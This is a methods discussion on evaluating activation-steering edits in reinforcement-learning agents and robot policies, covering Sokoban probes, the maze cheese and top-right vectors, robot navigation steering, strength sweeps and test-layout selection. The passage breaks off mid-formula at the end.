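Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, steered an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban. Its network has three layers with a memory that carries over from step to step, and each cell of that memory corresponds to a square of the board. The researchers trained linear probes on the memory at each square. Some probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which direction. Others predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Each probe learns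 a vector for each possible answer (up, down, left, right or never), and the researchers used these as steering vectors.

They built levels with a short route and a long one. In one set, both routes lead to the part of the board with the boxes. In the other, three boxes sit next to targets and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either route. Without steering, the agent takes the short route, as it should. To steer it onto the long one, they added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent moved in that direction.

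An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The base policy doesn't take this route by default, and a damaged agent is unlikely to succeed because it still has to get all four boxes onto targets. For comparison, Bush and colleagues repeated the interventions with vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar size. The success rates below are averages over five probes of each kind.

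| Layer steered | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short path can stop the agent from taking it. Their results also varied widely. For the agent's route at layer 3, the five random probes had an average success rate of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so at least one must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. Comparing a steering vector with a single random one could therefore give very different results depending on which random vector was used. The trained probes still did much better than the random ones at layer 3, but at layer 1 their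 advantage for the box's route is much smaller than 56.2% suggests.

These rates don't separate levels that the agent solved by the short route from levels that it failed to solve, so the 19.4% of failures for boxes at layer 3 could come from ineffective steering or from damage to the agent. Each set of 200 levels also consists of only 25 designs, each in eight rotated or reflected versions, so a confidence interval calculated as if the 200 levels were independent would be too narrow.

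Further tests by Bush and colleagues showed that keeping the agent on the long route required discouraging the short one as well as pointing the agent at the long one. When they left out the "never" vectors and kept only the direction vectors, success fell, and it fell much further for the agent's route than for the box's. Making the vectors much weaker or stronger also reduced success.

The experimenters also tried to make the agent play better. In another 200 levels, one box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. If the agent pushes the near box straight onto its target, it blocks the corridor and can no longer finish. The agent solved none of these levels unaided, but it solved most of them when the experimenters made it wait a few steps first, which gave the network more time to compute. They could also replace the waiting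 with steering, by adding a vector representing the agent entering the corridor, the box moving out of the way, or both, and removing it as soon as the agent had moved the box. With suitable choices of layer and strength, the agent then solved levels that it otherwise always failed. The first push decides the episode in these levels, so a measurement at that step would have predicted the result fairly well.

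### Single-step scores in the same game

Taufeeque and colleagues measured success at single steps rather than over whole episodes, using a Sokoban agent with the same architecture. On difficult levels, they edited the network's memory at the current square of the agent or a box and checked whether the next move changed as intended. It did so 49.3% of the time with probes for the direction of boxes, but only 7.1% of the time with probes for the direction of the agent.

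The agent often did not push boxes into places where they would get stuck, so Taufeeque and colleagues added a best-case score. They tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious dead end. This raised the rates to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent, with no change to the edit itself. The lower score counts as failures some cases in which the agent avoided making the level unsolvable.

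The 20.7% figure is far below the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues reported for the agent's route, but the experiments differ. Bush and colleagues used hand-made levels in which both routes lead to a solution, and they edited several squares over many steps. On difficult levels, most alternative moves are bad, and an edit at one square contradicts the rest of the network's plan, which stays intact. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that this contradiction made the network malfunction. They also found that when they stopped steering the agent towards a poor plan, it usually found a better one and followed it. A successful edit at one step may therefore have no effect on the rest of the episode.

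In a later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) overwrote individual channels instead of using probes, and tested this on 10,000 single steps. They counted a step as a success if they could make the agent take a different action from the one it had chosen. The success rate was 99.7% for four channels that pass the next action to the output, 86.3% for twenty channels that represent the planned paths of boxes, and 53.2% for ten channels that represent the agent's own path. They attribute the last figure to steps on which the agent is pushing a box, when the channels for its own path have no influence.

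The next-action channels score much higher than the box channels on single steps, so an evaluator using these scores would choose them. But they hold only the immediate move, so steering a whole route through them would mean working out the route in advance and overwriting them at every step. The box channels hold moves that the agent will make much later, which is the information an experimenter would need to change to redirect a plan.

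### Steering after a failure

Even a clear count of successes can mislead if the steered and unsteered policies don't get the same number of chances. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering raised a robot's success rate from 37.2% to 74.4%. The robot's policy, AwareVLN, follows written directions through a building. It is built on a pretrained vision-language model and isn't a reinforcement-learning agent in the sense that the maze mouse is.

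AwareVLN sometimes writes out its reasoning before it acts and otherwise acts directly. In simulation, it reasoned on 12% of calls with its usual camera, but on only 3% with a low fisheye camera like the one on the real robot. Makowski and colleagues computed a vector by taking the difference between the model's average activations when it reasoned and when it acted directly. They added this vector while the model produced its first output token. In 306 simulated situations, the share of calls with reasoning rose to 55% at a strength of 1 and to 100% at a strength of 4. Random vectors never raised it above 3%. This is good evidence that the vector triggers reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reasoning helps the robot find its way.

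The test on the real robot covered eight scenes and twelve instructions. Each trial started with the unsteered policy. If the robot committed to a wrong choice without correcting itself, or got stuck in a loop, an operator declared a failure and switched the steering on. The robot then recovered in 59.3% of cases. The percentages are consistent with 43 trials, in which the robot succeeded 16 times without steering and recovered from 16 of the 27 failures after steering was switched on, for 32 successes in total.

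Makowski and colleagues' 37.2% success rate for the unsteered policy counts one attempt per trial, while the 74.4% rate includes a second, steered attempt whenever the first one failed. The combined rate therefore can't be lower than the unsteered rate, even if the steering is useless or harmful. They describe no trials in which the unsteered policy got a second attempt after a failure. If an unsteered second attempt had the same 37.2% chance of success as the first, the total would rise to about 61% without steering.

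That calculation probably overstates how well the unsteered policy would do. Trials that fail once are likely to be harder than average, and a robot stuck in a loop may well stay there. The steering probably did help in some of these cases. The recovery rate is more informative, but with 27 failures its 95% interval runs from about 41% to 75%, and there is no control group to compare it with. The operator also supplied information that the policy did not have, namely that it had failed. Makowski and colleagues acknowledge this and call for methods that detect failures automatically.

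A fairer test would randomly assign the robot, after each failure, to continue with the steering vector, with a random vector of the same size or with no edit, and would allow the same extra time in all three cases. The random vector is needed because any disturbance might be enough to break a loop. Running the steered policy from the start in every trial would also be worthwhile, because the existing protocol can't show whether steering would have caused failures in any of the 16 runs that succeeded without it.

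## Choosing the layouts and states to test on

An edit's success rate depends on the test layouts as much as on the edit itself. The maze agent's behavior varies with the cheese's location and the maze's size, so the same edit can look excellent on one set of mazes and useless on another. Readers can interpret the rate only if they know which mazes the evaluator used and how the evaluator chose them.

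### How the layout affects the unedited mouse

Mini and colleagues measured how much the unedited mouse's choice depends on the maze. They ran one episode on each of 10,000 random seeds and discarded mazes that had no decision square or had the cheese in the top-right 5×5 region, where it was during training. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the mouse ate the cheese 71.4% of the time.

Next they tried to predict the outcome from the layout alone with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. They considered eleven features, mostly distances between landmarks such as the cheese, the decision square and the corner. Six were useful on their own, but several of these nearly duplicated one another, which made their weights unstable. Only three kept the same sign in all 2,000 random splits of the data:

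- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances is larger. Together, the three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of held-out mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse reaches the cheese. The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. Leaving it out lowers the accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowers it by less than one percentage point. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the mouse samples its actions. If it eats the cheese in a maze with probability 0.6, even the best guess about a single episode is wrong 40% of the time.

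The pattern also appears in other agents. Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on 13 agents, each trained with the cheese in a top-right region of a different size, using about 550 mazes for each agent. The number of steps to the cheese and the distance from the cheese to the corner had negative weights for all 13. The straight-line distance from the decision square was less consistent: its weight was zero for three agents and positive for another.

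This dependence can make a useless edit look moderately successful. Suppose the unedited mouse eats the cheese in 90% of mazes where the cheese is near the corner and in 40% of mazes where it is far away. An evaluator tests an edit that is meant to stop the mouse from eating cheese but does nothing. The mouse will leave the cheese alone in 20% of episodes if 80% of the test mazes have the cheese near the corner, and in 50% of episodes if 80% have it far away.

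Discarding mazes also changes the base rate, because the mouse will usually eat cheese that lies on its way to the corner. If it ate the cheese in all 4,761 discarded mazes, its rate would be 85% over the full 10,000, compared with 71.4% over the mazes that were kept. Both rates are correct, but the lower one is the right one for an experiment on the agent's goals, because it covers only mazes where the mouse has to choose between the cheese and the corner.

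### Where an edit can send the mouse

The edited policy also depends on the layout. To see how, Mini and colleagues drew retargetability heatmaps, in which the colour of each open square shows its normalised path probability when the edit targets that square. The heatmap for a maze with 100 open squares therefore needs 100 edits, one for each square.

The heatmaps show that some squares are much easier targets than others. The easy ones lie on or near the route from the start in the bottom-left to the top-right corner, which Mini and colleagues call the top-right path. In their plot for the first 100 maze seeds, the average score falls as the target gets further from this path, counted in steps through the maze. The edit they used sets one cell in each of seven channels to +2.3.

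The unedited mouse similarly tends to ignore real cheese that is far from the corner. Copying the activations of all eleven cheese-tracking channels from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right had the same result, and the mouse usually went to the top-right anyway. The mouse seems to apply the same preferences to an edit that imitates cheese as it does to real cheese.

However, part of the curve's slope could reflect maze size rather than distance. Small mazes have no squares far from the top-right path, so the averages at long distances come only from large mazes, while those at short distances come from mazes of every size. Plotting one curve per maze size would separate the two effects.

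### Success and gain

The mouse often follows the top-right path even without an edit, so Mini and colleagues also plotted, for each target, the ratio of edited to unedited normalised path probability.

The target with the highest success is often not the one where the edit has the largest effect. Here is an invented example with three targets in one maze, scored by how often the mouse arrives:

| Target | Arrives without edit | Arrives with edit | Gain | Ratio |
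|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the way to the corner | 80% | 90% | +10 points | 1.1 |
| In a nearby side branch | 30% | 60% | +30 points | 2.0 |
| At the end of a distant branch | 2% | 8% | +6 points | 4.0 |

The target on the way to the corner has the highest success rate, the one in the side branch has the largest gain, and the one in the distant branch has the largest ratio. The success rate is the right measure if the mouse needs to arrive. To judge what the edit contributed, it's better to use the gain and the ratio together, because either can mislead on its own. The ratio for the easy target can't exceed 1.25, because the mouse already arrives 80% of the time without the edit. The distant target's ratio of 4 looks impressive, but the mouse still fails to arrive in 92% of episodes.

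Averaging makes the ratio harder to interpret. Targets that the mouse hardly ever reaches without the edit can dominate the mean. The mean of the three ratios is 2.4, but total arrivals rise by a factor of only 1.4. Mini and colleagues' ratios are all above 1, but they are averages over the squares at each distance from the top-right path, so the edit could still have made the mouse less likely to reach some squares. Their ratios are also per step, so a ratio of 1.2 makes a specific 20-step path about 38 times as likely.

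The distinction between success and gain may also resolve a disagreement about maze size. Turner observed that the top-right vector usually has less effect in smaller mazes, and had none in one small maze. He said the agent tends to be harder to retarget in small mazes, but he didn't know why. The paper by Mini and colleagues, which he co-wrote, states the opposite, that the agent is harder to retarget in larger mazes.

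Both statements could be true if one is about success and the other is about the gain from an edit. In a small maze every square is close to the top-right path, so the mouse reaches most squares fairly easily without an edit, and an edit can add little. A large maze has remote squares that lower the average success, but it also gives an edit more opportunity to change the route. Imprecise targeting might also limit the gain in small mazes. Procgen fills the space around a small maze with walls, so a 3×3 maze takes up only about 2×2 cells of the 16×16 activation grid, and an edit to one cell can hardly target a single square. Plotting both success and gain against maze size would test these explanations.

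### Using a vector in another maze

The layout matters even more when an experimenter computes a vector in one maze and uses it in another. In the main test of the cheese vector, Mini and colleagues computed a new vector for each of the 100 mazes. Even then, the effect varied somewhat between mazes. In two of the mazes they examined closely, subtracting the vector had the same effect on the mouse's behaviour as removing the cheese from the image, but not in a third.

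Mini and colleagues found that a cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position, but they call these results qualitative. For example, the vector from seed 0 also made the mouse ignore the cheese in seed 795, which has different walls but cheese in the same place. They conclude that the vector depends on the position of the cheese and not on the walls. A more thorough test would use many pairs of mazes and plot the effect against the distance between the cheese positions in each pair.

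If the limit is two squares in each direction, a vector covers at most 25 of the 625 positions in a 25×25 grid, or 4%. One fixed cheese vector would therefore almost always fail on random mazes, but it might almost always succeed on mazes chosen to have the cheese in the original place. A report that a cheese vector works in 90% of mazes is hard to interpret unless readers know where the vector came from.

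Top-right vectors carry over to other mazes more easily, but not always. Turner added the vector from seed 0 to the activations in seed 2, and the mouse went to the top-right corner. In seed 28, the same vector pushed the mouse up and then right, but not quite as far as the corner. When he used a vector from a small maze, seed 1, in a much larger one, seed 60, the mouse navigated competently to the middle.

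The vector may partly encode a position in the image, which would explain the last result. Procgen draws a small maze in the middle of the image, so its top-right corner is near the centre of the 25×25 grid, and the vector would send the mouse to that same position in the large maze. A count of arrivals at the corner would record this as a failure and would not distinguish it from random wandering. An evaluator who tests transfer should therefore record where the mouse ends up and include pairs of mazes of different sizes.

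### Average and best-case scores in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the evaluator has to choose both levels and moments within them. The standard collection of levels is divided into unfiltered, medium and hard sets. Its makers built the harder sets from levels that earlier agents had failed to solve. The agent trained by Taufeeque and colleagues solves 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels but only 76.6% of the medium validation levels. A steering test on unfiltered levels would therefore contain far fewer situations in which the agent is already likely to fail.

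For their 2024 steering experiments, Taufeeque and colleagues used the hard set. Two formulas make the difference between their average and best-case scores precise. Suppose there are N states, each with three alternative directions *d*, and let y(s, d) be 1 if the edit in state *s* produces the move *d* and 0 otherwise. The average causal effect is the share of all attempts that succeed:

average = (1/3N) Σₛ Σ_d y(s, d)

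The best-case causal effect is the share of states in which at least one direction succeeds:

best case = (1/N) Σₛ max_d y(s, d)

A move counts toward the best case only if it doesn't create an obvious dead end. The average uses about 24,000 data points and the best case about 8,000, a ratio consistent with three directions per state.

Going from the average to the best case raised the score from 49.3% to 82.5% for boxes and from 7.1% to 20.7% for the agent. But a best-of-three score rises whatever the reason for the failures. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, at least one of three would succeed with probability

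1 − (1 − p)³

which is 87% for boxes and 20% for the agent. The reported scores are close to these values, so the increase alone is little evidence that the agent was avoiding dead ends. A direct comparison of success rates for safe and unsafe directions would be better evidence.

The average score estimates how often an experimenter can impose a direction chosen in advance, which is what steering normally requires. The best-case score estimates how often the edit can change the move at all, which is enough to show that the network uses the information. For the agent's own direction, the best case is almost three times the average, and three times is the maximum possible with three alternatives. If both scores come from the same states, the edit nearly always worked for only one alternative in the states where it worked at all.

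Levels with two equally good solutions make steering look easier. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where the agent could go left or right around an obstacle to reach a box. Without an edit, it went right for three steps, turned back and went left. When they used the probe for the agent's direction to mark either path on the first step, the agent followed that path without turning back. The same probe scored 7.1% on hard levels.

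### Leaving out irrelevant states

In their later study of individual channels, Taufeeque and colleagues accepted any change of action as a success, so the results are comparable to the best-case scores and not to the averages. The table includes the two earlier probes, as theirs does:

| What was edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, copied across the board (4 channels) | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square (4 channels) | 98.9% |
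| Paths of boxes and agent together | 88.1% |
| Paths of boxes (20 channels) | 86.3% |
| Path of the agent (10 channels) | 53.2% |
| Box-direction probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-direction probe | 20.7% |

The comparison with the probes may be uneven, because the probe scores come from hard levels, whereas the later paper uses medium levels unless otherwise specified. The box channels beat the box probe by less than four percentage points, with margins of error of more than two points on each side, so easier levels could explain the difference. Easier levels are less likely to explain the whole gap between 53.2% and 20.7%.

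The 53.2% score includes box pushes, which the agent-path channels don't influence. If pushes made up 30% of the steps and the edit never worked on them, the score on the remaining steps would be 53.2 / 0.7, or 76%. If they made up 40%, it would be 89%. Calculating the actual score without pushes requires knowing their share of the steps.

Leaving out the pushes would be fair if the question is whether these channels control the agent when it walks freely. An evaluator can identify pushes from the board and the unedited agent's next move, without looking at the result of the edit. The filtered score would be misleading as an estimate of how often the edit works during a whole game, because a game includes pushes. An evaluator can answer both questions by reporting the score with and without pushes, along with the share of steps that are pushes.

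A second experiment in the same paper uses a riskier kind of filter. The network appears to mark obstacles with negative activations, which spread back along a planned path and erase it. In 512 levels, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for moments when a square on a planned path lost more than half its activation just after a neighbouring square's activation turned negative. They made the negative value positive and counted a success if the planned square no longer lost activation. This worked in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold moves far in the future, but in only 48.9% for those that hold moves in the near future.

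They point out that negative values in the near-future channels also help the network choose between competing paths and avoid dead ends, and that filtering out such cases would improve the result. This is probably true, but nobody can identify those cases by looking at the board. An evaluator would have to infer from the activations why a path disappeared, which is what the experiment is supposed to test. If the filter removes a case because the edit failed there, the score will rise even if the explanation is wrong.

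Filtering by the base policy's behaviour also needs care, because an edit that suppresses cheese-seeking can only show an effect in mazes where the mouse seeks cheese. When Turner tried the cheese vector on the other agents, he therefore defined success only for mazes where the unedited agent went to the cheese. He deliberately avoided looking at their results before predicting, with 80% confidence, that the method would work on at least 7 of the 14 agents. It worked on nearly all of them, but one agent, trained with the cheese always in the corner square, passed only trivially because it never goes out of its way for cheese.

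Selecting mazes by a single rollout and then using that rollout as the baseline biases the measured effect of an edit. Suppose the mouse eats the cheese with probability 0.9 in half of all mazes and 0.5 in the other half. An evaluator runs it once in each maze and keeps the mazes where it ate the cheese. In a second run with no edit, the mouse would eat the cheese in only about 76% of those mazes, because some of the first successes were lucky. An edit that does nothing would therefore appear to reduce cheese-eating from 100% to 76%. The evaluator can avoid this by running the base policy again on the selected mazes, or by selecting mazes by calculated probabilities instead of sampled episodes.

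### A procedure

Researchers should decide which layouts their claim covers, then draw the test set from them at random before seeing any edited behaviour. For mazes, they only need to write down a range of seeds and the rules for excluding some of them. The rules should depend only on the layout or the unedited policy, and the report should give the number of mazes each rule removed. Other environments vary in more ways. In simulated football, the opponent is part of the test conditions, and Poupart and colleagues checked that the effects of their edits carried over to other opponents. For robots, the amount of clutter matters, since the constant speed steering in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* was harmful in cluttered scenes.

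The layouts used to build the edit should be separate from those used in the final test. Poupart and colleagues used three non-overlapping sets of chess puzzles to fit the vectors, set their strength and measure the result. Mini and colleagues were less strict in their maze experiments, tuning the value of +5.5 on seed 0 and then including seed 0 among their 100 test mazes. One maze in a hundred can hardly change the average, but a striking picture of seed 0 is weak evidence about other mazes. Near-copies of a layout also belong in the same set as the original. If an evaluator tunes an edit on one of the hand-made Sokoban levels of Bush and colleagues, its rotated and reflected versions no longer count as new.

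The evaluator should divide the test layouts into groups (strata) by the features that are likely to matter. For the maze agent, these are the target's distance from the top-right path, the size of the maze and the base policy's preference. The evaluator can estimate the preference from the three distances in the regression, or calculate the unedited mouse's probability of reaching the cheese from one forward pass per square. The evaluator should also oversample rare groups, because a random sample may contain too few of their layouts to support a conclusion.

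The following invented results are for an edit that is meant to send the mouse to the corner instead of the cheese, with 100 mazes in each group:

| Base policy's chance of eating the cheese | Share of all mazes | Corner first, no edit | Corner first, edit | Cheese first, edit | Neither, edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 15% | 88 | 96 | 2 | 2 |
| 20% to 80% | 30% | 45 | 85 | 9 | 6 |
| Above 80% | 55% | 4 | 50 | 20 | 30 |

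The edit succeeds in 231 of the 300 mazes, or 77%. But mazes where the mouse strongly prefers the cheese are more common than their one-third share of the test set. To estimate the success rate in mazes as Procgen generates them, weight each group by its share:

0.15 × 96% + 0.30 × 85% + 0.55 × 50% = 67%

Testing only on mazes where the mouse was undecided would have given a result of 85%. It would also have missed most of the episodes in which the mouse reached neither goal. Those episodes suggest that the edit damages the agent when the edit has to overcome a strong preference.

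A study should also report how much the results vary between layouts and describe the failures. In the chess experiment, the average gain barely varied between repeated fits, which shows that the fitting is reliable but not whether the vector helped on most puzzles or only a few. A plot with one point per layout, with the base result on one axis and the edited result on the other, would show this. For the failures, listing the seeds lets others examine them, and an interval shows how common they might be. The cheese vector made the cheese step noticeably more likely in one maze out of 100, which is compatible with a true rate between 0.2% and 5.4%. If there had been no such case in 100 mazes, the true rate could still have been almost 4%.

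## Setting the strength of the intervention

Each success rate in the previous sections applies to only one intervention strength. The same vector may have no effect at a tenth of that strength and severely disrupt the agent's behavior at ten times that strength, so an evaluator who tries only one value can't tell a useless vector from a badly scaled one. Evaluators usually address this with a strength sweep, which repeats the same test at a series of strengths.

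### The top-right vector from 0.5 to 20

Turner added the top-right vector at five strengths in a single maze, seed 0, and drew an arrow map for each:

| Strength | Effect on the mouse |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Slight |
| 1 | Strong attraction to the top-right corner |
| 5 | Goes up instead of down in the right-most column |
| 10 | Mostly unaffected, but more likely to go up in the right-most column |
| 20 | Much more likely to go down or left on every square |

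The effect isn't proportional to the strength. Doubling the strength from 0.5 to 1 makes a clear difference, while going from 1 to 5 adds little. Turner was puzzled that behaviour was still roughly reasonable at 10, but he called the action probabilities at 20 garbage.

At a strength of 20, the mouse's behavior is disordered but not random, since it prefers to move away from the corner wherever it stands. The added vector has probably become much larger than the activations that depend on the mouse's position, so the later layers receive nearly the same input on every square. Because those layers mostly multiply and add, doubling a very large input roughly doubles the gaps between the logits, and the softmax puts almost all the probability on the same one or two actions everywhere. If those actions had been "up" and "right", the mouse would have reached the corner in some mazes, and the excessive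 strength would have looked successful. An evaluator can catch this by checking whether the edited policy still acts differently on different squares.

Mini and colleagues tried tuning the strengths of the cheese and top-right vectors, but it made no appreciable difference, so they kept −1 for the cheese vector and +1 for the top-right vector. But the right strength may not carry over to another network. When Turner subtracted the cheese vector in an agent trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 14×14 squares, the result was messier, and he suspected that a smaller strength would have worked better.

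### Running and reading a sweep

A sweep of intervention strengths should include zero and both signs. The strengths should grow by a constant factor, because the right order of magnitude is usually unknown, and should range from one too weak to change anything to one that clearly breaks the agent. If the best result lies at the end of the range, the range is too short.

*QPILOTS* (2026) steers simulated robots with estimates of future reward instead of editing activations, but its strength also has to be set. On most groups of tasks, success peaked at strengths between 0.1 and 0.5. On one puzzle task, success stayed flat below 1 and rose only at 2, so a sweep that stopped at 1 would have made a working method look ineffective. The extended sweep ended at 2, so a higher strength might do better on that task.

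Success and damage belong on the same plot. Here are invented results for an edit that is meant to send the mouse to the corner instead of the cheese, with the same 100 mazes at each strength:

| Strength | Corner first | Cheese first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 26 | 72 | 2 |
| 0 | 27 | 71 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 35 | 63 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 58 | 40 | 2 |
| 1 | 84 | 13 | 3 |
| 2 | 87 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 62 | 3 | 35 |
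| 8 | 18 | 2 | 80 |

Strength 1 is a better choice than strength 2, because failures in the last column have barely begun to rise there. Strength 2 has the highest count in the corner column, but its lead of three mazes over strength 1 could easily be chance. The cheese column is misleading on its own, since it makes the edit appear to keep improving up to strength 8. Counting the mazes where the mouse reaches neither goal is only a crude measure of damage, and a fuller sweep would also test abilities that the edit should leave alone.

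The best strength can differ between tasks even for one robot and one way of building the vector. In *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*, a strength of 1 adds exactly the shift in activations that reinforcement learning produced. These are the success rates, in per cent, on three sets of simulated manipulation tasks:

| Tasks | No edit | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
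| Goal | 82.8 | 88.2 | 84.4 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| Object | 95.4 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 98.8 |
| Spatial | 85.0 | 86.4 | 92.0 | 90.0 | 90.2 |

The best strength is 0.5, 2.0 or 1.0, depending on the row. Using the best strength for each row raises the average from 87.7% with no edit to 93.0%, while using 1.0 throughout gives 91.3%. The 91.3% figure is the better guide for someone who has to set the strength before knowing the task. A strength of 2.0 is best for the Object tasks, but using it throughout lowers the average slightly, to 87.4%.

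The strength can vary during an episode. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a feedback controller that weakens the push towards high speed when speed becomes harmful. This controller can also provide the starting point for a second controller trained by reinforcement learning. Without that starting point, task success with the second controller fell from 75% to 65%, below that of the unsteered robot. A controller that varies the strength has its own settings, and an evaluator has to sweep those too.

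### Testing both signs

Reversing either maze vector does not reverse its effect. The cheese vector works only when subtracted, and the top-right vector works only when added.

If an edit is small enough, the network's response is close to linear, so adding and subtracting the vector must have nearly equal and opposite effects on the logits. The one-sided results mean that strengths of +1 and −1 are well outside that range. Measurements at ±0.1 would show whether the effects start out symmetrical and where they start to differ. The published comparisons of opposite signs use only a strength of 1, so they also don't show whether the ineffective sign would have an effect at a greater strength.

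Robot experiments give another reason to test both signs. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered π0.5, a robot policy that learned mainly from demonstrations, on 15 simulated tasks with changed backgrounds or object positions. For each task, they trained linear classifiers to recognise activations from failing rollouts, and used the classifiers' weights as steering vectors. In six of the 15 tasks they ended up adding the vector, even though subtracting it makes the activations look less like failure. In one of these six, putting milk in a basket, success rose from 19% to 73%.

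Lei and colleagues suggest that each vector represents a property that a successful robot needs in the right amount, and that the robot may start with too little or too much of it. Alternatively, the classifier may pick up a by-product of failure, which predicts the outcome without causing it. In either case, the classifier's labels alone aren't enough to determine whether adding or subtracting the vector will help.

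Their plots of success against strength typically rise steadily, fall steadily, or rise and then fall. They tested one sign first and tried the other only if success fell steadily. This saves many rollouts, but it could miss a task where the first sign helps a little and the opposite sign helps a lot. A steady fall also doesn't guarantee that the other sign will help, since it may also reduce success or leave it unchanged, as with the maze vectors.

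### Choosing a strength on separate episodes

The best result in a sweep is partly luck. Suppose a robot's true success rate is 44% with or without steering, and an evaluator tests five strengths with 20 rollouts each. The standard error of each measured rate is about 11 percentage points, so the highest of the five will be around 57% on average, and the vector will appear to add 13 points. If the evaluator tries both signs at each strength, the expected best of the ten settings rises to about 61%.

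The protocol of Lei and colleagues largely avoids this. They tested five strengths with 20 rollouts each on one random seed, then ran 150 rollouts over three seeds at the chosen strength. The average success rate over the 15 tasks rose from 44.4% to 66.2%, far too large a gain to be explained by luck in the first test. In three tasks, the strength that had looked best gave no improvement in the longer test. One success rate stayed at 84.7%, and the others fell from 70.0% to 66.7% and from 40.7% to 36.7%. Some failures like these are expected when the strength is chosen on 20 rollouts. If the seed from the first test was among the final three, a third of the final test wasn't fully independent, and it would be cleaner to leave that seed out.

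In one comparison, *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* compares the unsteered policy at each stage of training with the best result from a sweep of steering settings at that stage, so steering gets many attempts and the unsteered policy gets one. A comparison between steering methods in the same paper is also uneven. At each layer, COAST is tested with twelve combinations of settings, while steering with the simple difference between average activations is tested at three strengths. If all the settings were equally good, the best measured result of twelve would on average exceed the true success rate by 1.6 standard errors, and the best of three by 0.8.

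The paper also averages each method's three best settings, which reduces the effect of a single lucky result but still favors COAST. The simpler method has only three settings, so its average includes any that are far too weak or too strong, while COAST's average leaves out its nine worst. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of settings, choose one for each method on some episodes, and score it on others. Random vectors used as a control need the same treatment, because a random vector with a tuned strength is harder to beat than one with a fixed strength.

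### Weak edits in many places

An experimenter can also make an edit stronger by applying it in more places. Mini and colleagues compared three versions of the edit that imitates cheese in the maze network:

| Channels edited | Value written in each | Sum of the values | Length as a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 7 | +2.3 | 16.1 | 6.1 |
| 11 | +1.0 | 11.0 | 3.3 |

Editing eleven channels weakly worked better than editing one strongly. The eleven-channel edit had a higher normalised path probability than the single-channel edit, although its largest value is less than a fifth as big and its length is smaller. The strength of both edits was tuned, so the gap doesn't come from a poor choice of strength for channel 55, the single channel. Later layers may combine the channels, so that small changes with the same effect add up, while a single channel has limited influence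 however much it is changed. The sum of the values is twice as large for the eleven-channel edit, which fits this explanation. The table also shows that when edits change different numbers of activations, which one is stronger depends on how strength is measured.

In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues multiplied their "never" and direction vectors by a range of strengths and applied the direction vector to between zero and three squares of the long route. Success was highest at intermediate strengths. Applying the direction vector to more squares raised the success rate at low strengths and lowered it at high strengths.

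Bush and colleagues' explanation is that a weak edit doesn't change the agent's plan enough, so editing more squares helps, while a strong edit already pushes the activations outside their usual range, and editing more squares pushes them further. If this is right, an evaluator has to sweep the strength and the number of squares together in a grid, because the best value of each depends on the other.

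### Comparing strengths across layers

Experiments that added a constant to a whole layer of the Heist agent show that the constant's raw value can be a misleading measure of the intervention's strength. The experimenter placed the three keys and the gem in the four arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks, so the agent could go straight to any of them, and shuffled their positions between trials. Without the added constant, the agent went to the blue key first in 93% of trials.

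| Layer edited | Constant added | Object | Agent goes there first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| Late | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| Early | +0.3 | Red key | 75% |
| Early | +0.4 | Gem | 12% |

In the late layer, a positive constant sent the agent to the green key in almost every trial, while the best negative constant sent it to the red key only about half the time. The red key is always the last one in training, which may be why the agent was harder to steer there first. At the most extreme constants, the agent more often collected nothing, though it still usually reached something.

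In the early layer, constants of about ±0.3 were enough to steer reliably, though an edit of that size would be slight in the late layer. The sign doesn't carry over either, since the red key needs a negative constant in the late layer and a positive one in the early layer. These differences may arise partly because a constant added early passes through more layers. Adding *c* to all the inputs of a convolution shifts its outputs by *c* times the sum of the weights, and each further layer can enlarge the shift.

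The peaks can also be narrow. In the early layer, raising the constant from +0.3 to +0.4 was enough to make the agent choose the gem first noticeably often. A sweep in steps of 0.5 would have missed both results. The percentages are the highest from a sweep over many constants, so new trials at the same settings would probably give slightly lower ones. A slight drop matters little for the green key at 94% but more for the gem at 12%.

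One way to put layers on a common scale is to measure the edit relative to the activations. Lei and colleagues use

h′ = h + sα (‖h‖ / ‖v‖) v

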